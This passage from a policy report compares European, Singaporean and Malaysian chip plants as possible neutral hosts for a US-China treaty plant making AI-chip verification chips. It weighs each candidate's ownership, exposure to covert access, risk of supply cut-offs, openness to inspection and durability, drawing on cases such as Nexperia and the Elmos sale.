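Nexperia failed the endurance test. The three governments had withdrawn or suspended their measures by the end of 2025, according to Business Reporter's *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation, upholds decisions including Chinese CEO suspension*. A year later the company was still divided, and courts in two countries were supporting opposite sides. A treaty plant would need an agreed tribunal whose rulings both rivals' courts had to accept. Otherwise, a commercial dispute could keep the plant closed long after the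 governments had settled their own.

### Differences from a treaty plant

Nexperia was a commercial company owned entirely by one side. A plant owned by an international organization would have no Chinese parent for the United States to put on its Entity List, and no owner who could make it order wafers from another of his companies. The host agreement could also exempt the plant from the Goods Availability Act or its equivalent. The Dutch case doesn't show whether a government would respect that exemption in an emergency.

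No treaty committed the United States or China to keep Nexperia supplied. A similar ban on a treaty plant would break an agreement and might lead the other side to abandon it, so each government would have more to lose by imposing one. The case also provides little evidence about chip integrity, because the dispute was over control and deliveries, and Nexperia's customers did not need its chips to monitor a rival.

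The car industry's need for Nexperia's chips gave governments a strong reason to restore supply within a month. If a verification plant stopped supplying chips, it might have no customers pressing it to resume, since AI companies in both countries might be content to go without monitoring.

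## European foundries as hosts

Nexperia's factories make components much simpler than a verification chip, but at least seven other organisations run or are building plants in Europe that could make some version of one. The plants' owners range from the world's largest foundry to a German state. None of the plants could make an AI chip with a built-in guarantee processor. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft law known as Chips Act 2.0, says the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres. It also mentions a possible plant for such chips, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Until Europe has such a plant, it can host production only of separate verification chips.

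### Seven candidates

| Plant | Location | Who controls it | Process nodes | Wafers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Dresden, Germany | US-based company, mostly owned by an Abu Dhabi state investor | 55 to 22 nm | 300 mm | Growing towards 1 million wafers a year by the end of 2028 |
| ESMC | Dresden, Germany | TSMC of Taiwan, with 70 percent | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | 300 mm | None yet; 480,000 wafers a year planned |
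| STMicroelectronics | Crolles, France | Listed company; the French and Italian states hold 27.5 percent together | Mainly 28 nm and older | 300 mm | 14,000 wafers a week planned for 2027 |
| X-FAB | Germany and France, with other plants in Malaysia and Texas | Listed company with a Belgian main shareholder | 110 nm and older | Mostly 200 mm | Roughly 100,000 wafers a month at all sites |
| ams OSRAM | Premstätten, Austria | Listed company | 180 nm and older | 200 mm | Commercial, mainly sensors |
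| EM Microelectronic | Marin, Switzerland | Swatch Group | Well above 100 nm | 200 mm or smaller | Commercial, mainly low-power chips |
| IHP | Frankfurt (Oder), Germany | State of Brandenburg | 250 and 130 nm | 200 mm | Research quantities |

ESMC, the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the only one still under construction. It held a topping-out ceremony on 14 September 2026, and its president said work was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026). dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026) puts the cost at €10 billion, half of it German government aid. 廖 (2026), in *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產*, gives the end of 2027 as the start of production. Large deliveries before 2028 look unlikely, because the machines will not arrive until the second half of 2027 and will take months to install and adjust.

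The bigger plants could easily make enough chips. If a 28-nanometre verification chip measures 50 square millimetres, a 300 mm wafer holds about 1,300 of them. If 80 percent work, ten million chips a year would take about 9,500 wafers, or 2 percent of ESMC's planned output.

At 130 nanometres the same circuit would need roughly 20 times the area, about 1,000 square millimetres, which is more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A simpler chip that only signs short records might take 5 square millimetres at 28 nanometres and 100 at 130. Making ten million of the 130-nanometre version a year would take about 46,000 of the smaller 200 mm wafers. X-FAB could make that many, but IHP would need a new production line. The choice of plant depends heavily on what the treaty requires the chip to do.

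### American and Taiwanese control

GlobalFoundries has its headquarters in New York State, and Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment company, owns most of its shares. Its Dresden plant has the right machines and long experience at 28 and 22 nanometres. But the company also makes chips for the American military at its US plants, and in 2024 the US government awarded it up to $1.5 billion to expand them. That year the Commerce Department also fined it $500,000 for sending wafers without a licence to a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. Even if the verification chips were made in Dresden, China would have to accept them from a company that the US government funds, buys from and can punish.

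Bosch, Infineon and NXP each hold 10 percent of ESMC, so they cannot outvote TSMC. The plant will run on TSMC's processes, and its first specialists are training in Taiwan. TSMC has already stopped supplying Huawei under American rules, and in 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a crisis over the island is the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States. The greater difficulty is that such a crisis would cut the Dresden plant off from TSMC's engineers when both countries most needed reliable monitoring.

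### European companies and a public institute

STMicroelectronics has its headquarters in Geneva but is legally a Dutch company, so the Amsterdam court that removed Nexperia's chief executive could also hear a dispute about its management. France and Italy hold their shares through a joint company and propose members of the supervisory board. In 2025 the board turned down Italy's candidate, and the Italian economy minister publicly withdrew his support for the chief executive. The United States and China would need very precise rules for appointing a plant's managers, since even two allies can quarrel over one board seat.

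The company also has much to lose in China. It has a joint venture in Chongqing for power chips and has arranged for Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, to make some of its microcontrollers. Its French and Italian plants use American machines. Dependence on both rivals might encourage STMicroelectronics to treat them equally, but it also gives each a way to pressure the company.

X-FAB makes chips only to other companies' designs. Its older processes do not need immersion lithography machines, so it could buy more of its equipment second-hand and stock more spares. However, the US government could put pressure on it by threatening its Texas plant. Ams OSRAM and EM Microelectronic mostly make their own groups' products and would have to give up factory space to a customer that sends inspectors. news.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren* reports that ams OSRAM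 won approval in 2025 for €227 million of Austrian aid for a new wafer plant. EM Microelectronic's plant is the only one of the seven outside both the EU and NATO, though Swiss neutrality would not oblige it to keep supplying both sides in peacetime.

IHP is a research institute owned by the state of Brandenburg, with basic funding from the German federal and state governments. It specialises in fast radio and optical circuits and makes small batches of chips for universities and companies. It has also published an open process design kit, the rules and models engineers need to design a chip for a particular fab. Most foundries show theirs only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A German research project used IHP's process and open-source design software to make a prototype security module, a chip that stores keys and signs data. The prototype is the nearest thing in Europe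 to a small verification chip that anyone can study from design to silicon.

| Controlled by | Ownership | Covert access | Cut-off | Inspection | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company | Fails | Exposed, mainly to the US | Fails | Difficult for Chinese inspectors | Poor |
| A Taiwanese parent | Fails | Exposed to both | Fails | Difficult, as TSMC guards its processes | Very poor |
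| European companies and states | Passes in part | Exposed to both | Fails | Possible on a separate line | Uncertain |
| A public institute | Passes best | Exposed to both | Fails, but stockpiling is easier | Passes best | Uncertain |

A European owner can do little about covert access on its own. In 2015 Germans learned that the BND, the CIA's former partner in Crypto AG, had for years used search terms from the American NSA to spy on European officials and companies. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that hackers linked to China had been inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020, looking for chip designs. The United States and China would each have to assume that the other could gain covert access to an ordinary European plant, and would need the continuous monitoring that Aarne and Petrie propose.

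### Investment screening and the Elmos sale

Investment screening lets a government review foreign purchases of local companies and block them on security grounds. Under a 2019 EU regulation, member states share information about such purchases and the European Commission can give an opinion, but each country decides for itself. In December 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on stricter rules that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in semiconductors.

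Elmos, a German maker of car chips, agreed in December 2021 to sell its Dortmund wafer plant to Silex Microsystems, a Swedish subsidiary of China's Sai Microelectronics, for €85 million. German newspapers reported in October 2022 that the government was about to approve the sale against the advice of its domestic intelligence service. After a public outcry, the cabinet blocked the sale on 9 November.

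The plant worked at about 350 nanometres, a technology from the 1990s, so China had little to learn from it. In 2023 Elmos sold the plant to an American company, Littelfuse, for a slightly higher price. Germany evidently cared more about who bought the plant than about what it could make. If China tried to buy half of an existing German fab to share with the United States, it would probably meet the same resistance, even at a mature node.

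A new plant might avoid the problem, since German screening covers purchases of existing businesses but generally not new factories built by foreign investors. A later government could change this, so the host agreement would have to guarantee both rivals' stakes, including the right to replace one Chinese or American shareholder with another.

### Exports to China

EU law controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses through a common list, and national authorities issue the licences. The list covers most chips that use strong encryption to keep data secret, but not chips that use cryptography only for signatures or to confirm identity. A verification chip that only signs its records might therefore be exported from Germany without a licence, whereas a guarantee processor that encrypts an AI chip's traffic would probably need one.

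Export permission would be easier to get for the United States than for China. A standing EU authorisation lets companies send most listed goods to the United States and a few other close partners without applying for each sale. It does not cover China, so a German office would have to license deliveries to Chinese data centres and could delay them. The treaty would need a matching authorisation for China.

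European rules are more favourable to inspection than American ones, because the EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. EU controls usually apply only when the technology leaves the EU, though they also cover some technical assistance connected with weapons or military use. A Chinese inspector could therefore watch a European machine at work in Dresden without a European export licence, but might need one to take the process data home. If the machine were American, American rules could still apply.

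### Why the blocking statute gives little protection

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex. It also keeps European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses that the laws cause them. The EU adopted the statute in 1996, when the United States tried to punish foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018, after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

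Most large European companies left Iran in 2018 anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project there rather than risk losing the American banks and investors it depended on. A fine at home was less of a threat because member states rarely enforced the statute.

In 2018 the German telephone company Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. Telekom's parent group was then earning about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could rely on the EU's blocking statute in a German court. If the evidence suggested that the company was obeying American sanctions, the company would have to prove that it had another reason. The court also required judges to consider whether cancelling the termination would expose the company to disproportionate losses, which gives companies that depend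 more on the American market a stronger defence.

A more basic flaw for a verification plant is that the statute's annex doesn't include the US export rules on chips and chipmaking tools. The Commission could propose adding them, and ASML might then break European law if it obeyed a US order to stop servicing the plant. But no European statute can make Lam Research or KLA send spare parts from the United States.

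### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026 to replace the EU's Chips Act of 2023. It is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026) records that national ministers debated it on 24 September. It has also gone to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), a briefing from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. The Commission wants to fund the programme from 2028 out of a general competitiveness fund, but on 2 December an assembly of EU regions demanded a separate chip budget, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

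The 2023 act did not distinguish between owners, so TSMC's Dresden plant could receive aid on the same terms as a European company's. Duchâtel (2026), in *The Architecture of Trusted Partner Alignment*, argues that the new proposal abandons this approach. The proposal would reserve its main benefits for "domestic undertakings". Despite the name, these include companies owned and controlled from countries that have a free trade agreement or a chip partnership with the EU, or that have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. The United States and Taiwan have signed that agreement, while China has been negotiating to join since 2007. Duchâtel concludes that the proposal formally places Chinese-controlled companies outside the EU's circle of trust.

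A jointly owned plant would fit the draft's rules badly. The draft counts a holding of 50 percent or more as ownership, but it also requires control. If an American company owned half of the plant and a Chinese company could veto its decisions, the American company would own enough shares but would not clearly have control. The draft doesn't mention international organizations, which aren't companies from any country. The plant could operate without this status but wouldn't get advantages such as a 12-month limit on permit decisions.

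It might be better off without them, because in a declared chip shortage the Commission could order plants with the new status to serve hospitals, power grids, armed forces and other critical users first. These orders would override private contracts, and the plant would owe its other customers no damages for the delay. Verification chips could therefore be late even if neither rival interfered. ESMC has already promised to accept such orders under the 2023 act in return for its aid.

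Two other provisions are worth copying. A plant seeking the status would have to give an assurance that no public service obligation imposed by a foreign government could prevent it from filling the EU's priority orders. The draft's preamble says that a company should tell the Commission if a foreign government asks for information about its chip business or demands that its own orders be filled first. A treaty could require the plant to report every such request to both rivals. A government could still make a secret demand, but a manager who obeyed it would be breaking the host's law.

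### The case for Europe, and Beijing's view of it

Europe already has people with the relevant skills. The chip and electronics cluster around Dresden has about 3,600 companies and more than 80,000 employees, dpa-AFX reports. The Bochum researchers who found altered circuits in finished chips also work in Germany. The 2023 act helped set up five pilot lines, where companies can try new processes before mass production, according to EPRS's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). IHP is a partner in the one for advanced packaging, so a plant there might not have to send its wafers abroad.

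European courts and regulators have also handled disputes that matter to powerful governments, and they publish much of their reasoning. European laboratories test passport and bank-card chips under an international standard called the Common Criteria, and for the more demanding certificates they audit the factories too. China is not among the countries that recognise each other's certificates, so it would need its own experts on the production floor, but a European plant would at least be used to outsiders checking its security.

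The main objection to a European host is Europe's alliance with the United States. Most EU countries are in NATO, the Netherlands has restricted sales of ASML's machines to China, and several EU countries have joined Pax Silica. Europe also depends on China for rare earths and, as the Nexperia crisis showed, for packaging. Duchâtel puts American companies' share of the European cloud market at more than 70 percent, and US law can require them to hand over data they store abroad. A verification plant would therefore have to keep its design files and process records on its own computers.

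Chinese leaders have long said they want Europe to act independently, which implies that they doubt it does. At a summit in April 2022, Xi told EU leaders he hoped they would form their own view of China and pursue an independent policy towards it. When the Netherlands widened its controls on ASML's machines in September 2024, China's commerce ministry blamed the United States for coercing other countries. China also arranged the resumption of Nexperia's exports with Washington.

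Germany's treatment of Huawei is better evidence of independence. In 2019 the US ambassador warned that the United States might share less intelligence with Germany if it allowed Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. Germany allowed it for another five years, then agreed with network operators in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the core of those networks by the end of 2026. Germany can evidently resist American pressure for years, but a verification plant would have to last longer.

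### Which plant comes closest

Of the European foundries, IHP comes closest to being a suitable host. Neither rival has a stake in it, it has no commercial parent to protect or threaten, and both rivals can already study its process design kit. Inspectors can also image chips made at its nodes more easily than chips made at 28 nanometres. IHP would suit a treaty that began with a few thousand trusted processors for guarded facilities, but it could not supply processors for millions of AI chips. Its process would also be a poor choice for a guarantee processor that has to handle all of an AI chip's traffic.

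The institute would need a separate production building with its own packaging and several years of spare parts. An international body would have to take ownership of the building, because the federal government could overrule any promise Brandenburg made to China. Germany would have to exempt the site from export licensing, emergency orders and intelligence operations, and admit Chinese and American inspectors on equal terms. The United States would have to license American machines and servicing for the life of the treaty.

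If engineers found that the chip had to be made at 28 nanometres, Crolles would be the better starting point. STMicroelectronics could provide the process and staff for a separate line, under the same exemptions from the French government. But the line would need immersion lithography, and each rival could use the company's business in its country to interfere. Before choosing between the two sites, the rivals could have IHP make a trial batch of a simple signing chip and let laboratories in both countries take the chips apart.

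## Singapore as a host

Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips (Ang 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). One of its plants makes chips at 28 and 22 nanometres, so Singapore could mass-produce verification chips, which a research institute like IHP could not. Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China, and its government says it treats them alike. But foreign companies own almost all of the country's chipmaking capacity, and China would have to accept a host with close military ties to the United States.

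### What Singapore can make

| Plant | Owners | Process nodes | Wafers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMC, Pasir Ris | UMC of Taiwan | 28 and 22 nm in the newer plant | 300 mm | Growing to 1.3 million wafers a year at two adjoining plants |
| GlobalFoundries, Woodlands | GlobalFoundries | Mainly 40 nm and older | 300 and 200 mm | About 1.2 million large and 700,000 small wafers a year |
| SSMC, Pasir Ris | NXP, 61 percent; TSMC, 39 percent | 140 nm and older | 200 mm | Commercial since 2000 |
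| VSMC, Tampines | Vanguard of Taiwan, 60 percent; NXP, 40 percent | 130 to 40 nm | 300 mm | 44,000 wafers a month planned by 2029 |
| Institute of Microelectronics | Singapore government | Research processes | 200 and 300 mm | Small batches |

UMC began commercial production at its newer plant in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan semiconductor firm UMC pours billions into Singapore* (2026). UMC says the first phase can process 30,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the plant could make ten million 28-nanometre verification chips of 50 square millimetres each in about ten days.

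GlobalFoundries opened its latest expansion in Singapore in 2023. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *GlobalFoundries opens US$4 billion expansion facility in Singapore* gives the site's capacity as 1.5 million 300 mm wafers a year. This figure seems to count smaller wafers by area, since the expansion added 450,000 wafers a year to the 720,000 large and 692,000 small ones listed in IET's *GlobalFoundries opens $4bn chip plant in Singapore*.

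VSMC opened its first Singapore plant on 28 September 2026. It had produced its first 40-nanometre chips in June and expects mass production in early 2027, according to UDN's *世界先進跨入12吋時代 VSMC新加坡新廠啟用、首期產能全數被包下*. This node could suit a verification chip well, since the Bochum team's images revealed changes more reliably at 40 nanometres than at 28. The same circuit would take up about twice the area it would at 28 nanometres, but ten million chips a year would still need less than 4 percent of VSMC's planned output. Getting a place on the line would be difficult, because customers have already booked the whole first plant, according to Chen (2026) in *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2*.

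TSMC has more influence over these plants than the table suggests. It owns about 19 percent of Vanguard, according to The Straits Times' *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first plant in Singapore, to create 1,600 jobs*, and it licenses manufacturing technology to VSMC. A crisis over Taiwan could cut off VSMC, SSMC and UMC's plants from the engineers they rely on, as it could ESMC in Dresden. UMC also has plants in Xiamen and Suzhou, where China could put pressure on it. In 2020, UMC paid a $60 million fine in the United States for trade-secret theft.

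Singapore's government founded the chip foundry Chartered Semiconductor in 1987 but sold it in 2009 to Abu Dhabi, which merged it into GlobalFoundries. A state investment company also sold its share of SSMC to NXP and TSMC, according to Microwave Journal's *NXP Semiconductors raises stake in SSMC*. If the rivals relied on Singapore's government to own a verification plant, the treaty would have to stop the government from selling the plant.

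### A policy of not taking sides

Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan explained the policy to parliament in February 2025, saying that in a divided world it was important "for me to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". Singapore's trade is three times its GDP, and the country wants to be useful to larger powers without letting them use it, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

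Singapore enforces UN sanctions and the export control lists of four multilateral groups, but not rules set by a single country. It still expects companies to take account of foreign rules that apply to them, and it won't let them use Singapore's reputation to evade those rules. A customs advisory in April 2025 extended this policy to all trading partners (WorldECR, 2025), so China's rules on rare earths should get the same treatment as American rules on chips. The arrangement is not evenly balanced, because the United States belongs to all four groups and China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

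In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Singapore made an exception for Russia by imposing sanctions that the Security Council had not ordered, since Russia could veto such an order. Singapore restricted dealings with four Russian banks and banned exports to Russia of military goods and of listed electronics, computers and information security products. Its leaders argued that a small state can't accept a larger country invading its neighbour. Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries.

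A ban like the one Singapore imposed on Russia could stop deliveries to Chinese data centres, because a verification chip that encrypts data could well count as an information security product. Singapore might not respond to an attack on Taiwan as it did to the invasion of Ukraine, because it does not recognise Taiwan as a state. But China couldn't be sure, so it would want the same advance exemption from wartime bans that a Swiss plant would need.

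Singapore also lets American forces use its air and naval bases under an agreement that runs to 2035. It holds exercises with the Chinese navy too, but China has no comparable access. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among the first members of Pax Silica. Ang quotes the economist Ruben Durante, who calls Singapore the kind of "trusted node" that the United States wants in its supply chains.

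### The server prosecutions

In February 2025 Singapore's police raided 22 places after an anonymous tip, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The American companies Dell and Supermicro had sold servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The servers probably contained Nvidia AI chips that the United States restricts, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, and Singapore did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Prosecutors estimated that the alleged frauds involved about $390 million, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025).

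Prosecutors charged the men with lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers, not with breaking American export law, which has no force in Singapore. Singapore can therefore punish people who deceive companies bound by American export controls, even if it refuses to enforce those controls itself.

The same reasoning could apply to a verification plant. An American toolmaker might require buyers to promise that Chinese engineers will not study its machines. If the plant's managers made that promise while planning to admit Chinese inspectors, Singapore could prosecute them for fraud. The plant would need American permission for the inspections before it ordered the machines.

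Prosecutors charged a fourth person in the case in April 2026 and four companies in July, when police blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about 55 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. In November they charged a fifth person and two more companies over 917 servers worth more than $100 million. These three defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The courts had not decided the case by then, almost two years after the raids.

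Police also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. They found too little evidence to charge its former chief executive, but barred her from returning because they judged she had given them inaccurate information. The investigation of the company and six other people continues.

On 12 November 2026 the home affairs ministry complained about the lack of American help. Singapore had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to get Supermicro to cooperate and had received little help, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singapore's conduct looks more like independent law enforcement than obedience to Washington. It still served an American interest, and no Chinese export rule has yet led to similar prosecutions.

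### How Beijing and Washington have responded

China has punished Singapore for its foreign policy before. In 2016, Singapore called for respect for legal processes after an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. Jin Yinan, a strategist at China's National Defence University, said on state radio that China should punish Singapore. That November, Hong Kong customs seized nine Singapore army vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan and held them for two months. China's foreign ministry used the seizure to object to Singapore's military ties with Taiwan.

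Relations have since recovered, and Pax Silica has not visibly damaged them. The two governments were discussing AI cooperation within days of the San Francisco Declaration. China has also used Singapore for sensitive diplomacy, as when Xi met Taiwan's then president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015.

The United States sees Singapore as both a partner and a possible route for restricted chips to reach China. In early 2025 American officials investigated whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought such chips through third parties in Singapore, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Suspicion also grew because Nvidia had billed 22 percent of its sales in one quarter of 2024 to Singapore. Singapore replied that companies often centralise their billing there, and that goods physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent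 of Nvidia's revenue.

Joining Pax Silica did not protect Singapore from further pressure. Three months later, the US government opened a trade investigation into its manufacturing, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written Comments by the Government of the Republic of Singapore* (2026). The November rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips followed.

Hedging has worked for Singapore because its government can decide case by case, giving one rival something and the other something else. The government does not always explain its decisions. In the February 2025 debate, Balakrishnan declined to give details of talks with the United States about chip supply because he did not want to weaken Singapore's negotiating position.

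The host of a verification plant would have to give up much of this freedom, because it would have to promise years in advance to admit inspectors and ship chips, and keep that promise even if one rival objected. The limited trust that let Cold War neutrals trade with both blocs would not be enough, because China can't check whether Singapore has privately agreed to help an American agency.

### The five tests, for a foundry and a public line

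The Institute of Microelectronics is the obvious alternative to a commercial foundry. It belongs to A*STAR, the government's research agency, and works mainly on packaging, optical chips and power electronics. In 2025 the government announced a new national fab for semiconductor research.

| Test | Commercial foundry | Public line at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Fails | Passes in part |
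| Covert access | Exposed to both | Exposed to both |
| Cut-off | Fails | Fails, but stockpiling is easier |
| Inspection | Difficult without the parent company's consent | Possible if a treaty requires it |
| Endurance | Poor | Uncertain |

A public line would have no parent company in Taiwan or the United States, but Singapore's ministers would control it. They also have wide powers over commercial plants. Under a 2024 law, they can designate a company as critical to national security, veto changes in its ownership and appoint someone to run it. The host agreement would have to exempt a verification plant from this law, just as an agreement with the Netherlands would have to exempt one from the Goods Availability Act.

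Both rivals have tried to recruit people with access to secrets, working in or from Singapore. In 1965 Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew revealed that the CIA had tried to buy information from a Singapore intelligence officer about five years earlier. In 2020 a Singaporean academic, Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in Washington to working for Chinese intelligence. Singapore said in 2025 that a hacking group called UNC3886, which security researchers link to China, was attacking its critical infrastructure. Singapore's security service is capable and has strong legal powers, which would help keep foreign spies out of the plant, but neither rival could easily check what the service itself was doing there.

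Singapore's plants depend on the same foreign machines as Europe's, and Singapore has little land, fuel or water. It generates most of its electricity from imported gas and buys water from Malaysia, although it recycles much of the water its fabs use. Packaging could also be a problem. STATS ChipPAC, a large packaging company based in Singapore, has belonged to the Chinese company JCET since 2015, so the United States would probably refuse to let it handle verification chips. With the institute's expertise in packaging, the plant could do that step on its own site instead.

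In June 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security checked shipments at Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and Singapore's government learned only then that the United States was interested in the company. China would want its inspectors to have equal rights at a verification plant. Singapore already hosts organisations to which both the United States and China belong, including the secretariat of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC and a large Interpol centre. Neither gives foreign engineers access to a production line, but Singapore has laws for granting immunity to international staff.

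The same party has ruled Singapore since 1959, and this stability helps the arrangement last. But if American ships used Singapore's naval base during a conflict with China, China would find it hard to regard a plant a few kilometres away as neutral.

The institute would be the better choice for a first batch of a few thousand chips, and for packaging and testing chips made elsewhere. It is less ready than IHP to make the wafers because it does not specialise in logic chips. It has also worked closely with the American toolmaker Applied Materials since 2012. Making millions of chips a year would require a new public fab or a separate line at UMC. A new fab could license a 40-nanometre process, but might have to do so from a Taiwanese or American company. An international body would then need permanent rights to the process, including the right to repair and change it without the licensor.

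### What Singapore would gain or risk

The plant would add little to Singapore's economy, which already makes a tenth of the world's chips. The gain would be political, because both rivals would have a reason to keep Singapore safe and supplied. Singapore could also ask for guaranteed access to AI chips and machine parts in return for hosting the plant.

Hosting the plant would mainly put Singapore's existing chip industry at risk. If the United States objected to how Singapore ran the plant, it could delay machines for GlobalFoundries or UMC, and China could hold up rare earths or cargo, as it did the army vehicles. Singapore might have to risk several large plants to defend one small one. A corrupted chip would also damage the reputation for honesty that Singapore's ports, banks and courts depend on. That gives Singapore a strong reason to run the plant honestly, but also a reason to hide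 a breach if it found one first. The overseers would therefore need their own access to test results and a duty to report problems to both rivals and the host at the same time.

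## Malaysia, India and the Gulf states as hosts

Malaysia, India and the Gulf states trade heavily with both the United States and China, and none belongs to NATO. They have less experience making chips than Europe or Singapore, and much of what they have announced does not exist yet.

| Plant | State in December 2026 | Who controls it | Process nodes | Wafers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
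| SilTerra, Kulim, Malaysia | Running | DNeX of Malaysia, 60 percent; a Beijing fund, 40 percent | About 180 to 110 nm | 200 mm | 10 million mask layers a year planned for 2023 |
| Semi-Conductor Laboratory, Mohali, India | Running | Indian government | 180 nm | 200 mm | Small batches |
| Tata Electronics, Dholera, India | Under construction | Tata, with technology from PSMC of Taiwan | 110 to 28 nm planned | 300 mm | Up to 50,000 wafers a month planned |
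| Gulf states | No commercial fab | None | None | None | None |

### SilTerra's Malaysian and Chinese owners

The Malaysian government founded SilTerra in 1995 as a strategic national interest, according to The Vibes' *DNeX, China-based CGP Fund buy SilTerra for RM273 mil cash* (2021). The foundry lost money, and in February 2020 the state investment fund Khazanah began looking for a buyer. Foxconn and X-FAB, which already had a Malaysian plant, reportedly joined the bidding. The Star's *Silterra draws multiple bids* (2020) describes confusion over whether a foreign company could own a majority stake.

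In 2021 Khazanah sold 60 percent to DNeX, a Malaysian technology company, and 40 percent to CGP, an investment fund in Beijing. DNeX still held its 60 percent at the end of 2025, according to its *Dagang NeXchange Berhad Annual Report 2025*.

SilTerra planned to have capacity for 10 million mask layers a year by early 2023, according to The Star's *Silterra invests RM645mil to boost capacity* (2022). A mask layer is one pattern printed on one wafer. Ten million simple signing chips at 130 nanometres would take about 46,000 wafers. If each wafer needs 30 layers, that is 1.4 million layers, or a seventh of the planned capacity. SilTerra could therefore make signing chips in large numbers, but its nodes are too old for a guarantee processor that handles all of an AI chip's traffic.

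SilTerra would benefit from the business. In 2025 it lost RM104.6 million before tax and write-downs, on revenue of RM639.1 million (about $150 million). DNeX blames the loss mainly on a power failure at the Kulim industrial park, which cut production and shipments. Neither rival caused the failure, but it would still have delayed verification chips, so a plant at Kulim would need its own power supply.

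Having owners from different countries has not made SilTerra neutral. Its shareholders include a Chinese fund but no American one, and a shareholder can usually appoint directors and see information that outsiders can't. SilTerra also sells to China, and in 2021 it agreed to supply $400 million of wafers to ChipOne, a Beijing company that designs display and fingerprint-sensor chips, according to The Sun's *SilTerra in US$400 million deal to supply wafers to China’s ChipOne*. The United States would have good reason to worry about who can access the production floor.

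China has little reason to feel secure either, because DNeX can outvote the Chinese fund. The two owners agreed on how to fill SilTerra's board in a letter of July 2021, shortly before the sale closed, but then disputed their agreements. DNeX began arbitration against a company in the fund's group in November 2022, and DNeX's report for 2025 still describes the dispute.

A 40 percent holding has one legal advantage. If the United States put the Beijing fund on its Entity List, the restrictions would not automatically extend to SilTerra, even if the suspended Affiliates Rule were in force, because the rule requires at least 50 percent ownership. But the Commerce Department could still list SilTerra by name. Mixed ownership would reassure both sides only if each could see as much of the plant as the other and neither could run it alone. SilTerra's ownership doesn't provide that balance, because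 the Chinese side has a minority stake and the American side has none.

### Malaysia's agreement with the United States

On 26 October 2025 Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Under the text in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It would also stop its companies from undermining those controls, and cooperate in restricting the companies' dealings with firms on the Entity List.

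Singapore has refused to do this for any single country. If the agreement took effect, the Malaysian government would have to help enforce the American rule on chips for Huawei. A verification plant in Malaysia would then need exemptions from two governments instead of one to supply Huawei's data centres.

Under another article, Malaysia could not make American companies reveal a production process as a condition of doing business there. A Malaysian law that forced American toolmakers to open their machines to treaty inspectors might therefore break the agreement. Government purchases are exempt, so a state-owned plant might be able to write inspection rights into its purchase contracts for the machines.

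The United States could also end the agreement and restore its earlier tariff if Malaysia made a new trade pact with a country "that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that Malaysian critics call this a "poison pill". The clause would probably not affect a verification treaty, because it covers only free trade and preferential economic agreements, and because the United States would have signed the treaty too.

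None of these obligations binds Malaysia yet. The agreement takes effect only after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia has not ratified it. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the agreement was based. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on 16 March and seemed to back away from this the next day. It also argues that the security articles may have survived the ruling because they did not depend on the tariff law.

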